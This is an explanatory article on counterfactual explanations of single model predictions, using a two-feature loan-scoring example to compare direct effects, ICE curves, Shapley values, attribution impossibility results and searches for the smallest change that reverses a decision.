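# Counterfactual explanations of single predictions: what changing one input reveals about a model

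## Predictions, features and what-if questions

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision identifies facts about the case that, had they been different, would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give such explanations to the people their decisions affect. In their main example, a person who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Such explanations rest on a simpler quantity, the direct counterfactual effect, which is the amount a model's output for one case changes when one input changes and all the others stay the same.

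Lenders, employers, medical providers and courts now commonly use models that score people. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult risk assessment tools when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Companies such as Upstart use machine learning to predict whether a loan applicant will be able to pay.

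### A model and one applicant

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns one number, the score. Each place in the list is a feature, such as income, and the values for one case make up an observation, x. An organisation turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022), the decision is favourable when the score is at least the threshold t.

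Most of these functions are too long to write on one line. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features (race, earlier grades and entrance exam score), and even that network had 941 adjustable weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same observation always gets the same score.

Take a lender whose model has only two features, income I and savings S, both in thousands:

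f(I, S) = 0.4 I + 0.6 S

The lender grants a loan when the score is 40 or more. An applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 25. The score is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 = 16 + 15 = 31, nine points short, so the lender refuses.

The applicant may now ask "what if?" in three ways that ordinary speech hardly separates:

- What would the model have output for other inputs?
- What would the model have output if the applicant's circumstances had been different?
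- Would the applicant in fact have repaid the loan?

Anyone who can run the model can answer the question about other inputs, but they can't answer the questions about circumstances or repayment by running it, however many times they try.

### Other inputs

To find out what the model would output for an income of 60 and savings of 25, one enters those values and reads the result. This requires no data on other borrowers, no theory of household finance and no knowledge of the model's internals. The answer is exact because the question is only about what f returns. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) describes most counterfactual explanations as assuming a fixed, deterministic classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories such as "grant" and "refuse") and features that can be changed independently of one another.

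The answer to a what-if question describes only how the model behaves. Wachter and colleagues explain why by comparing a model with a person who holds a belief. Someone might think a man trustworthy because he is a Capricorn, and would not think so if he had a different star sign. This is true of the believer even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Similarly, if a lender's formula awarded points for being a Capricorn, changing an applicant's star sign would show the effect of those points but provide no information about who repays loans.

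A function will also accept inputs that could not describe a real person. When Wachter and colleagues searched for alternative inputs to their grade model, the search at first returned students whose race, coded as 0 or 1 in the data, had values such as 0.3 and −0.4, and the network still produced scores for them.

### Different circumstances

Suppose instead that the applicant had been earning more. Their savings would probably be higher too, since people who earn more can save more. No number of queries to the function f would show how much higher, because f takes income and savings as separate arguments and contains no information about how one depends on the other.

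The missing piece is a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable results from its causes and from background variables. The lender's model turns the applicant's savings into points, while a structural causal model describes how the applicant came to have those savings. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the standard definition by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the system; observed variables; one function for each observed variable, which computes it from its direct causes and its background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

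For the applicant's world a single equation will do:

S = 0.5 I + U

Savings equal half of income plus a background term U, which covers everything else that affects savings, such as an inheritance, cheap rent or a long illness. Income is determined outside the model. This applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 25, so U = 25 − 0.5 × 40 = 5.

The equals sign does not show which way causation runs. The equation can be rearranged as I = 2(S − U), but a gift paid into the savings account would not raise anybody's salary. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine. The barometer reading is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and setting it to zero does not change that pressure.

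Setting the barometer by force is an intervention. In a structural causal model, an intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Intervening on the applicant's income also changes savings, because the savings equation, S = 0.5 I + U, still holds. Intervening on savings replaces that equation with the chosen value, and income stays at 40.

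Causal researchers distinguish interventions from observations because the two can give very different results. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the hospital's records will show patients on expensive treatments doing worse. Similarly, the average savings of people who earn 60 may differ from what this applicant would have saved on 60, if whatever led those people to earn more also affected how they save.

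In this framework, a counterfactual is an intervention applied to one individual after the fact. Pearl's procedure for computing it has three steps. The first, abduction, infers the background factors from what actually happened, which here gives U = 5. The second, action, replaces the equation for the altered variable with its new value. The third, prediction, recomputes everything downstream with the background factors unchanged. The applicant's new income and recomputed savings then go into f, and the resulting change in the score is the total effect of the change in income.

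Changing one input to a model can give a different answer from changing the same thing in the world, where other inputs may change with it. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, whose lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. If the balance stays the same, the person needs a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to qualify. A person who took the $100,000 figure as advice would therefore aim for a salary $15,000 higher than necessary.

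These answers are only as good as the equations, which are hard to obtain. Plečko and colleagues concede that researchers almost never observe the true functions or the distribution of the background factors. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out of their proposal partly because it is very difficult to build an accurate account of how, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies depend on one another, and someone then has to explain it to a lay person. The 0.5 in the applicant's equation is an assumed value, which a real lender would have to estimate and might get wrong.

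Karimi and colleagues treat "what would have happened" and "what will happen if" as the same computation, as long as the laws governing the world do not change. Plečko and colleagues object that a person's background factors can change over time even when the laws do not. Their example is a student who fails an exam, goes to the teaching assistants' office hours and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability is much the same, but their sleep and stress may differ. So U = 5 is the right value for calculating what the applicant's savings would have been on a higher income, but it is only a guess if the applicant gets a raise and reapplies next year.

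### Repayment

Asking whether the applicant would have repaid the loan means imagining that the lender had approved it, with the applicant's income and savings unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that anyone studying automated decisions should distinguish between predictions, decisions and outcomes. Here, the score of 31 is the prediction and the refusal is the decision. The outcome would have been repayment or default, but neither could occur because the lender refused the loan.

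An action can also change a prediction without changing the fact it is meant to predict. König and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid based on their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get a better result from the model but is just as infectious as before. Likewise, an applicant who borrowed 20 from a relative on the day of the application would have higher savings on the form, but it is far from obvious that the lender's money would be any safer.

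Lending records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its human loan officers. Where an officer had approved a loan and the system predicted default, the repayment records showed who was right. Where the officer had refused and the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour points out an asymmetry that matters for what-if questions. Researchers can rerun a model on any old case, so they can always get its output for a refused applicant, even though they can't observe whether that applicant would have repaid.

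A lot of information can be missing in this way. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses 9,780 applications for consumer credit at a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them using a scorecard with 13 characteristics. Of the accepted applicants, 169 defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,780 would have defaulted, and the default rate among the accepted is a poor guide because the bank turned away the people it thought most likely to default.

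Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, as an example in Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, shows. Adapted to lending, it supposes that a lender knows the outcome for a quarter of all applicants, that half of these defaulted, and that nothing on file distinguishes one applicant from another. One model predicts that everyone repays and another that everyone defaults, so each is wrong about half the known cases. If all the refused applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about one applicant in eight overall and the second about seven in eight. If they would all have defaulted, the figures swap, but the lender's records are the same in both cases.

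Any further conclusion requires an assumption about the people who were refused. Mansouri explicitly caps how far the odds of an outcome among the hidden cases may differ from the odds among observed cases with the same features. If half of the accepted applicants of some type default and the cap is a factor of two, the default rate among refused applicants of that type could be anywhere from one third to two thirds. That range is wide, and it applies to a group, so we still don't know whether this particular applicant would have repaid.

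### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "counterfactual", which has two meanings. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, a counterfactual is an outcome that nobody observed, such as whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that the lender never made, or how healthy a treated patient would have been without the drug. Each person gets one decision or one treatment at a time, so the data contain at most one of that person's possible outcomes, and the others have to be inferred. In research on explaining models, a counterfactual is an altered input, such as the applicant's file with a different income. Its output doesn't have to be inferred, because one can compute it by running f.

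*From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) compares how counterfactuals are used in statistics and in explaining models. Both uses start from a what-if question, but they differ in most other respects, including their purpose, what they modify, the assumptions they need and whether they concern causation or correlation. A statistician has to defend an estimate of an outcome that was not observed, while someone explaining a model can compute as many altered inputs as they like but has to decide which are worth showing to the applicant.

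Explanation researchers took the word "counterfactual" from philosophy. Wachter and colleagues start from a proposed condition on knowledge, that a person who knows something would not have believed it had it been false, and they borrow the idea of the closest possible world from the philosopher David Lewis. Under their formal definition, a model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another score if those variables had had other values "and all other variables had remained constant". They acknowledge that this treats the variables as independent of one another. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* even puts the word "counterfactual" in quotation marks when it introduces explanations of this type.

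People outside the field get no such warning. Under Wachter and colleagues' definition, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" means that the lender's model would have approved the application if only the income on the form had been different, which the lender can check in a moment. The applicant may well read it as a claim about what would have happened if they had actually earned more, and that also depends on how a higher salary would have changed the rest of the form.

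## The effect of changing one input on one prediction

To compute a direct counterfactual effect, or direct effect for short, one runs the model on the original observation x and on the altered one, and subtracts. If j is the feature to change and v is its new value, then

direct effect = f(x with feature j set to v) − f(x)

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to hold the other features at their observed values when the features depend on one another.

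The applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25 has a score of 31. With an income of 60 and the same savings, the score is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 25 = 39, so the direct effect is 39 − 31 = +8. The lender requires a score of 40 and refuses the loan in both cases, so someone who saw only the decisions would notice no difference between the two forms.

The effect of +8 is for changing income to 60. The effect is +4 for an income of 50, −4 for 30, and +9 for 62.5, which is just enough for the loan. In general, changing income to v has an effect of 0.4 × (v − 40). The direct effect of income for this applicant therefore depends on the new value, and a single number gives the effect for only one such value.

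In the lender's model, the curve is a straight line, so the effect of one change in income is enough to work out the effect of any other. In most models, the curve isn't straight. Suppose the lender stopped awarding points for income above 50. Raising the applicant's income to 50 would add 4 points, and raising it to 60 would also add 4. Someone who knew only the effect of raising it to 60 and assumed a straight line would conclude that raising it to 50 added 2 points, half the true amount. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends measuring effects over steps of a stated size, together with a measure of how non-linear the function is over each step. It also argues against summarizing a non-linear model with one average effect per feature, and proposes separate averages for different regions of the data.

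### Drawing the whole curve

A simple way to avoid choosing a point is to plot them all. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced plots of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show the score of one observation as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take one observation and fix all its features except the chosen one.
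2. Set the chosen feature to each value that it takes anywhere in the data, run the model each time and record the score.
3. Join the scores into a curve and move on to the next observation.

The direct effect of changing an input is the height of the observation's curve at the new value minus its height at the actual value. Computing these curves for a dataset of 1,000 observations takes a million runs of the model.

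*DALEX* (Biecek, 2018), a software package for explaining models, includes the same kind of curve under the name "ceteris paribus plot", from the Latin for "other things equal". In an example about apartment prices, Biecek concludes from the curves for one apartment that floor area has the largest effect on the prediction and that small changes in the year of construction have none. An analyst can also use such a curve to check a rule that the model should obey, for instance that the score never falls as income rises.

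ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. The centred version subtracts from each curve its own height at a common reference value. Goldstein and colleagues found the smallest or largest observed value most useful as the reference. Centring the applicant's curve at their actual income of 40 instead gives the curve of direct effects, 0.4 × (v − 40).

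The derivative version plots the slope of each curve, which the software estimates after smoothing the curve. In the lender's model, every applicant's income curve has a slope of 0.4, whatever their savings, so the slopes all fall on one line. Slopes that differ between observations indicate an interaction, meaning the chosen feature's effect depends on the values of other features.

### Averages and single cases

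The average of all the ICE curves is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 and which is still a standard picture of how a model uses a feature. Goldstein and colleagues showed how badly it can mislead with a simulation. They generated 1,000 observations from the equation

Y = 0.2 X1 − 5 X2 + 10 X2 + noise

where the term 10 X2 applies only when X3 is at least 0, and each X is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. They then trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict Y.

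When X3 is negative, each unit of X2 lowers Y by 5. When X3 is zero or more, each unit raises Y by 5 (−5 + 10). About half the observations fall on each side, so the slopes cancel and the model's partial dependence plot for X2 was nearly flat. The ICE curves formed two sets of roughly straight lines, one rising and one falling. An analyst who saw only the partial dependence plot would conclude that X2 hardly matters, which is wrong for practically every observation.

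Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern in a clinical trial of treatments for depression. They trained a model on 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, using the treatment and 37 other characteristics to predict each patient's symptoms after 15 weeks. Switching the treatment made no difference to the prediction on average, but it moved individual patients' predictions by up to three points in either direction, almost a fifth of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better on cognitive therapy and unmarried patients on paroxetine.

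A flexible model can produce such patterns from noise, so Goldstein and colleagues hid the real plot among 19 others made from data simulated without any interaction between treatment and the other characteristics. A viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot by luck, and it clearly stood out. This is decent evidence that the treatments work differently for different patients. It is much weaker evidence about any one patient, because the model explained only about 40% of the variation in symptoms even among the patients it was trained on.

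A person who wants to know how a model would respond to a change on their own form needs their own curve, which may not apply to anyone else. Averages may still describe a population well.

### Gradients

The gradient with respect to a feature is the slope of the ICE curve at the observation's actual value. For the applicant's income it is 0.4 points per thousand, and multiplying by 20 gives the direct effect of +8 only because the curve is straight.

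The gradient can miss the effect of a larger change, as X3 in the simulation shows. When X2 = 0.6 and X3 = −0.5, a small change in X3 has no effect in the equation, so the gradient is zero. But raising X3 to 0.5 activates the term 10 X2, which adds 6 to the output. The trained model behaved similarly, with nearly all of its response to X3 occurring between −0.025 and 0.025.

Decision trees are an extreme example. They sort cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and give every case in a group the same score. The gradient of a tree is zero almost everywhere, because the score changes only at the boundaries between groups (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*). A lender using a tree could truthfully tell an applicant that the gradient for income was zero, even if one more pound of income would have led to approval.

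### Replacing an input with random draws

Instead of choosing a new value, one can draw many values at random and average the results. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a family of measures that work this way. To measure the influence of income on an applicant's score, they would replace the applicant's income with the income of someone drawn at random from the population, and keep everything else on the form. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) gives a compact formula for one case:

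influence = average of [f(x) − f(x with feature j redrawn)]

Each term in the average is a direct effect with its sign reversed. If the mean income in the population is 50, the influence of income on the applicant's score is 0.4 × (40 − 50) = −4. Datta and colleagues also allow a fixed replacement instead of a random one. Always replacing the applicant's income with 60 gives an influence of −8, the negative of the direct effect of +8.

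An input's influence on a decision is how often the outcome changes when the input's value is redrawn from the population. The applicant needs an income of 62.5 for approval, so if a fifth of the population earns that much or more, income has an influence of 0.2 on the refusal.

Because the draw doesn't depend on the rest of the form, it breaks any correlation between the chosen feature and the others. Datta and colleagues trained models with and without gender as an input to predict which people in US census data had high incomes. For one type of model, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it, since other inputs carried much of the same information. The influence measure fell from 0.036 to exactly zero, as it should for a model that doesn't use gender as an input.

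Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people in the census data and found that, for more than half of them, changing any one feature alone had no influence on the decision. They explain this with a classifier that approves only people who are both old and rich. If someone is young and poor, changing either fact alone leaves them rejected, although changing both would get them approved. They therefore redraw sets of features together and measure how much each feature adds to the influence of the sets it joins. They use the Shapley value to combine these amounts into one number per feature.

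### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Applied to a model, it gives each feature a share of the difference between one case's score and the average score over a background dataset. The calculation starts from that average and fills in the case's own feature values one at a time, in a random order. Features not yet filled in continue to vary as they do in the background data. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the average score when that feature is filled in, averaged over all possible orders. SHAP is the most popular software for computing these values.

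Suppose the lender's applicants have a mean income of 50 and mean savings of 30, so the average score is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38. Filling in the applicant's income of 40 lowers the average to 34, a change of 0.4 × (40 − 50) = −4. Then filling in savings of 25 lowers it to 31, a change of −3. The order makes no difference in a linear model, so these changes are the Shapley values, and they add up to the gap of −7 between the applicant's score and the average.

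The value of −4 compares the applicant's income with other people's. It does not say what a rise of 20 would do, as a comparison of three applicants with the same savings shows:

| Income | Score | Shapley value of income | Direct effect of raising income by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31 | −4 | +8 |
| 50 | 35 | 0 | +8 |
| 60 | 39 | +4 | +8 |

The model responds to income in the same way for all three applicants, yet income's Shapley value is negative for one, zero for another and positive for the third. It would be a mistake to tell the applicant with an income of 50 that income has no effect on their score.

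The Shapley value also depends on the comparison group. If the background data came from people with a mean income of 30, the Shapley value of the original applicant's income would be +4 instead of −4. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, argue that using the training data as the background, as is usual, doesn't address what most refused applicants want to know, because it compares them with people who may be nothing like them. They suggest using similar cases that got the better decision as the background, and adding an arrow for each feature to show whether those cases have higher or lower values. If the background is a single form identical to the applicant's except for an income of 60, the Shapley value of income is 31 − 39 = −8, which is the direct effect with its sign reversed.

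Shapley values can also differ from the effect of changing one input because they split an interaction's effect among the features involved. In the simulation equation, when X2 = 0.6 and X3 is positive, the terms that involve X2 add 5 × 0.6 = 3 to the output, against an average of zero. The Shapley value gives 1.5 to each of the two features, but setting X2 to its average of zero, with X3 fixed, would lower the output by the full 3. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a feature's contributions in different orders have opposite signs and cancel, so an influential feature gets a value near zero.

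Datta and colleagues describe a man they call Mr X, whom a model classified as having a low income despite capital gains of over $14,000. Only 2.1% of people in the data with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might suspect that the model classified him this way because of his ethnicity or country of origin. The Shapley values attributed the result mainly to his marital status, his position in the household and his education. But he would have to run the model again to find out what it would have predicted if he had been married.

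### Inferring the curve from attribution scores

Attribution scores, such as Shapley values, assign each feature a share of a prediction, and people often use them to infer how a model would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be no better than guessing. As an example, they quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the rules had no effect on patients' survival.

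Their theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline, their term for the background data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Both properties hold for SHAP and for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

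The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around the case's own, and some of the baseline must lie outside the stretch of values the user is asking about. Second, for any shape the curve might have on that stretch, the class of models under consideration must include every model that follows that shape there and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy the second condition, but linear models do not.

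Under these conditions, for any shape of the curve near the case and any attribution score, some model in the class has both. A test based on the score therefore cannot reliably distinguish a rising curve from a falling one, or a flat curve from a steep one. Its guaranteed rate of correct detections is never higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms, so it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

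The reason is clearest in a model with only one feature, where completeness forces the feature's attribution to equal f(x) minus the average output. If a model uses only income and outputs 31 for our applicant and 38 on average, income's attribution is −7. If we then change the outputs for people who earn more than 80 so that the average drops to 25, the attribution becomes +6, although the model responds exactly as before to any change in the applicant's income between 30 and 60.

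These results concern the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time within 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and tested whether attribution scores could predict the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and similar local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. They also proved that the gradient is always reliable for sufficiently small changes, whereas complete and linear methods can fail however small the change, because they still depend on the model's outputs for inputs far from the one being explained.

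The models in Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility proof can be as simple as a straight line near the case and two more linear pieces elsewhere. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) therefore understates the result in calling it unsurprising on the grounds that a linear summary shouldn't be expected to capture a highly non-linear model. It also proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions with correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together to avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about rankings of correlated features, and describes it as complementary to Bilodeau and colleagues' result.

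A more serious reply is that users usually know something about the model, and Günther and colleagues work out how much this helps. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some model behaviour on other cases that the prediction alone does not. SHAP values are uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but become informative when the user knows a limit on the depth. Gradients become informative when the user knows that they are bounded and cannot change too quickly.

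Bilodeau and colleagues propose computing the curve instead of inferring it, by running the model on many altered inputs. They prove that this works if a limit on how steeply the output can change is known. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the question is whether it moves by 0.01 or more when the feature rises by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random trials would detect such a response at least 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of trials needed grows fast with the number of features that change together, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

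The limit on steepness is essential. Günther and colleagues show that if the model could be any continuous function, we can't infer anything about other inputs from any finite number of altered inputs that get a different decision. Direct effects have the same weakness. We can't infer the applicant's score at an income of 61 from the score of 39 at 60 unless we know something about how the model behaves between those incomes. If the lender guarantees that an extra thousand of income never changes the score by more than one point, the score at 61 must be between 38 and 40.

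## The smallest change that reverses a decision

A direct effect is the change in the score that results from a new input. Most counterfactual explanation methods work in reverse, starting with the decision the person wanted and searching for an input that would have produced it.

Wachter and colleagues' definition, which holds all other variables constant, also covers direct effects. For example, "With an income of 60, your score would have been 39" satisfies it, even though a score of 39 still means a refusal. But they add that an ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible, so finding one requires a search.

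For the applicant with savings of 25, the search is short. The lender requires a score of 40, so

0.4 × I + 0.6 × 25 = 40, which gives I = (40 − 15) / 0.4 = 62.5

The lender could tell the applicant that an income of 62.5 thousand would have been enough. This figure is a required input, whereas the direct effect of raising income to that level is a 9-point increase in the score.

The input value needed to reverse a decision depends on how far the case is from the threshold and how the model responds to that input. Another applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 35, scores 37 and needs an income of only 47.5. Raising income by 20 adds 8 points for both applicants. Someone who saw only the required increases, 22.5 and 7.5, might wrongly conclude that the model is three times as sensitive to income for the second applicant.

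There may also be no value of the input that reverses the decision. If the lender awarded no points for income above 50, this applicant could reach at most 35 points by earning more, so no salary would be enough to get the loan. The direct effect of a raise would still be positive.

### How the search works

Most models are too complicated to solve by hand. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the altered observation x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

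λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired score, d is the distance between the original and altered observations, and λ is a weight. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving away from the original. Whereas training adjusts the model's weights, this search adjusts the data. It works as follows:

1. Start from random feature values.
2. Adjust the values step by step to lower the sum, using the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks.
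3. Increase λ and continue until the score is close enough to the target.
4. Repeat from other random starting values and keep the best result, since a single run can get stuck at a point that is better only than its immediate surroundings.

To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and add up the results. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their own median. If five applicants have savings of 10, 20, 25, 30 and 90, the median is 25, the distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 5 and 65, and the median of those distances is 5. Replacing the 90 with 900 would still give 5, so one very rich applicant can't distort the measure.

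Suppose the median absolute deviation is 5 for savings and 10 for income. Raising the applicant's income by 22.5 is a distance of 22.5 / 10 = 2.25. Raising savings from 25 to 40 would also win approval, but it is a distance of 15 / 5 = 3, so the search changes income. If the deviation for income were also 5, the same income change would be a distance of 4.5, and the search would change savings instead.

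The weight λ controls how much missing the target counts in the search. At λ = 0.01, the search leaves the applicant's form unchanged. At λ = 0.05, it raises income to 56.25, which gives a score of 37.5. At λ = 1, it raises income to about 62.2, which gives a score of 39.9, and income approaches 62.5 as λ increases further.

Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to understand. If the search instead squared each scaled change before adding, the nearest approved form would have an income of 54.4 and savings of 30.4, because squaring makes one large change count for more than two moderate ones.

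### Impossible students

Wachter and colleagues tested three distance measures on their law-school network, which has two hidden layers of 20 units each. The network's predictions are on a scale where 0 is the average. For each of five students, the researchers asked what would have to be different for the prediction to be 0. Two of the students had above-average predictions, so for those two the researchers searched for weaker records.

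The third student had a grade average of 3.3, a test score of 28 and a predicted score of −0.77, and the data recorded the student as black. To avoid fractional values for race, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the closer result:

| Distance | Grade average | Test score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
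| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

All three altered students get an average prediction from the same network. The first has an impossible grade average because grades vary over a much smaller range than test scores, but the unscaled distance counts a point of either equally. Changing the grade average by 2, the test score by 0.9 and race by 1 gives a squared distance of 4 + 0.81 + 1 = 5.81. Leaving grades alone, raising the test score by 5.5 to 33.5 and changing race by 1 gives 30.25 + 1 = 31.25, so the search returns the impossible student. It also returned grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for two other students.

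The change of race appears under every distance measure, which is evidence that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. The advice about grades and test scores depends heavily on the distance measure, and the model does not determine which one is right. Wachter and colleagues call their distance measure a sensible first choice that should be refined for each subject and task. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that methods with different distance measures may explain the same decision differently.

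### What the nearest change leaves out

An applicant who is told that an income of 62.5 would have been enough learns nothing about savings, even though each extra thousand of savings adds 0.6 points and each extra thousand of income adds only 0.4. The explanation omits savings because they vary less among applicants than income does, so a change in savings counts as larger than an equal change in income.

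The nearest change can also suggest the wrong direction for a feature's effect. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, each unit of X2 lowers the output by 5 when X3 is negative and raises it by 5 otherwise. If X1 = 0, X2 = 0.2 and X3 = −0.1, the output is −1. Suppose the desired output is 2. Lowering X2 to −0.4 would produce it with a total change of 0.6. But raising X3 to 0 reverses the effect of X2, so raising X2 to 0.4 then gives 5 × 0.4 = 2, with a total change of only 0.3.

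The nearest change therefore raises X2, even though raising X2 alone from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the output from −1 to −2. A reader could easily but mistakenly conclude from the nearest change that raising X2 raises the output.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked participants whether a model's output would rise if one feature rose and the others stayed fixed, which is the question a direct effect answers. Participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether a longer one would cost more. Each price came from a different model, so participants couldn't learn how one model behaved.

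They left counterfactual explanations out of the experiment because the nearest change may not involve the feature in question, or may combine it with another change that reverses its effect. Their objection is therefore based on how these explanations work, and they did not measure how often people would be misled.

Chen and colleagues tested explanations including Shapley values from SHAP and scores from LIME, a method that approximates the model near one case with a simple linear formula. Twenty people saw each type of explanation. Those who saw LIME scores answered 69.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 41.4% for SHAP and 48.6% for people who saw no explanation. Guessing would get about half right. The researchers say they know of no explanation method developed explicitly for this question, but an ICE curve shows the answer directly.

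### Scores and decisions

A change can affect the score a lot without reversing the decision, as when our applicant's income rises to 60. Another applicant, with savings of 25 and an income of 62, scores 39.8. An extra 0.5 of income adds only 0.2 points to that score, but it is enough to get the loan.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that a feature can affect the score strongly without ever affecting the decision. Their example has three features, each equal to 1 or 0, and the system says yes when the score is at least 1:

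score = A1 + A2 + 10 A1 A3 + 10 A2 A3

When all three features equal 1, the score is 22. Setting A3 to 0 lowers it by 20, the largest direct effect of any feature, and A3 also has the largest Shapley value (10, against 6 for each of the others). But the answer is still yes at the new score of 2. If A1 and A2 are both 0, the score is 0 whatever the value of A3. So A3 never affects the decision.

A feature can also have an attribution score of zero even though changing it reverses the decision. In another of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples, setting A3 to 0 changes the decision, but A3 has a Shapley value of zero because its contributions in different orders cancel. This can't happen with a direct effect if the decision depends only on the score, because a change to a feature that leaves the score the same also leaves the decision the same.

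### Several explanations for one decision

The applicant could have been approved with an income of 62.5, with savings of 40, or with an income of 55 and savings of 30. Any combination for which 0.4 I + 0.6 S equals 40 would have led to approval. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several explanations, since the nearest one may involve something they can't change. Their search can supply these because runs from different starting values may end at different explanations.

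Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the number of explanations finite by fixing each feature's replacement value in advance, for example at the population average. They define an explanation as a set of features that changes the decision when all of them are replaced, but not when only some are. They applied this definition to data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Their model predicts default from 12 features, and a simulated lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 23%.

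One refused applicant, who wanted to borrow $28,000, had six explanations. Lowering the loan amount by $16,122, to the average, would have been enough on its own to reverse the decision. Each of the other five explanations changed income to the average along with something else, such as the length of credit history. Another refused applicant had 15 explanations and shared only one with the first, although SHAP ranked loan amount as the most important feature for both.

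These counts depend on the replacement values. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced each feature with the value they would expect for a similar approved applicant, the only explanation for each of these two people was that their income was about $33,000 too low. Loan amount was no longer part of any explanation because similar approved applicants had asked for similar amounts.

In *counterfactuals*, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) present a software package that can return many explanations at once. In their example, a model gives a bank customer a 38.2% probability of being a good credit risk, and the software looks for changes that would raise this to at least 60% while keeping age and length of employment fixed. It returned 53 candidates, and the 22 that reached the target all reduced the size of the loan. One changed only the loan size, from 12,680 to 7,460, which raised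 the probability to 67.8%.

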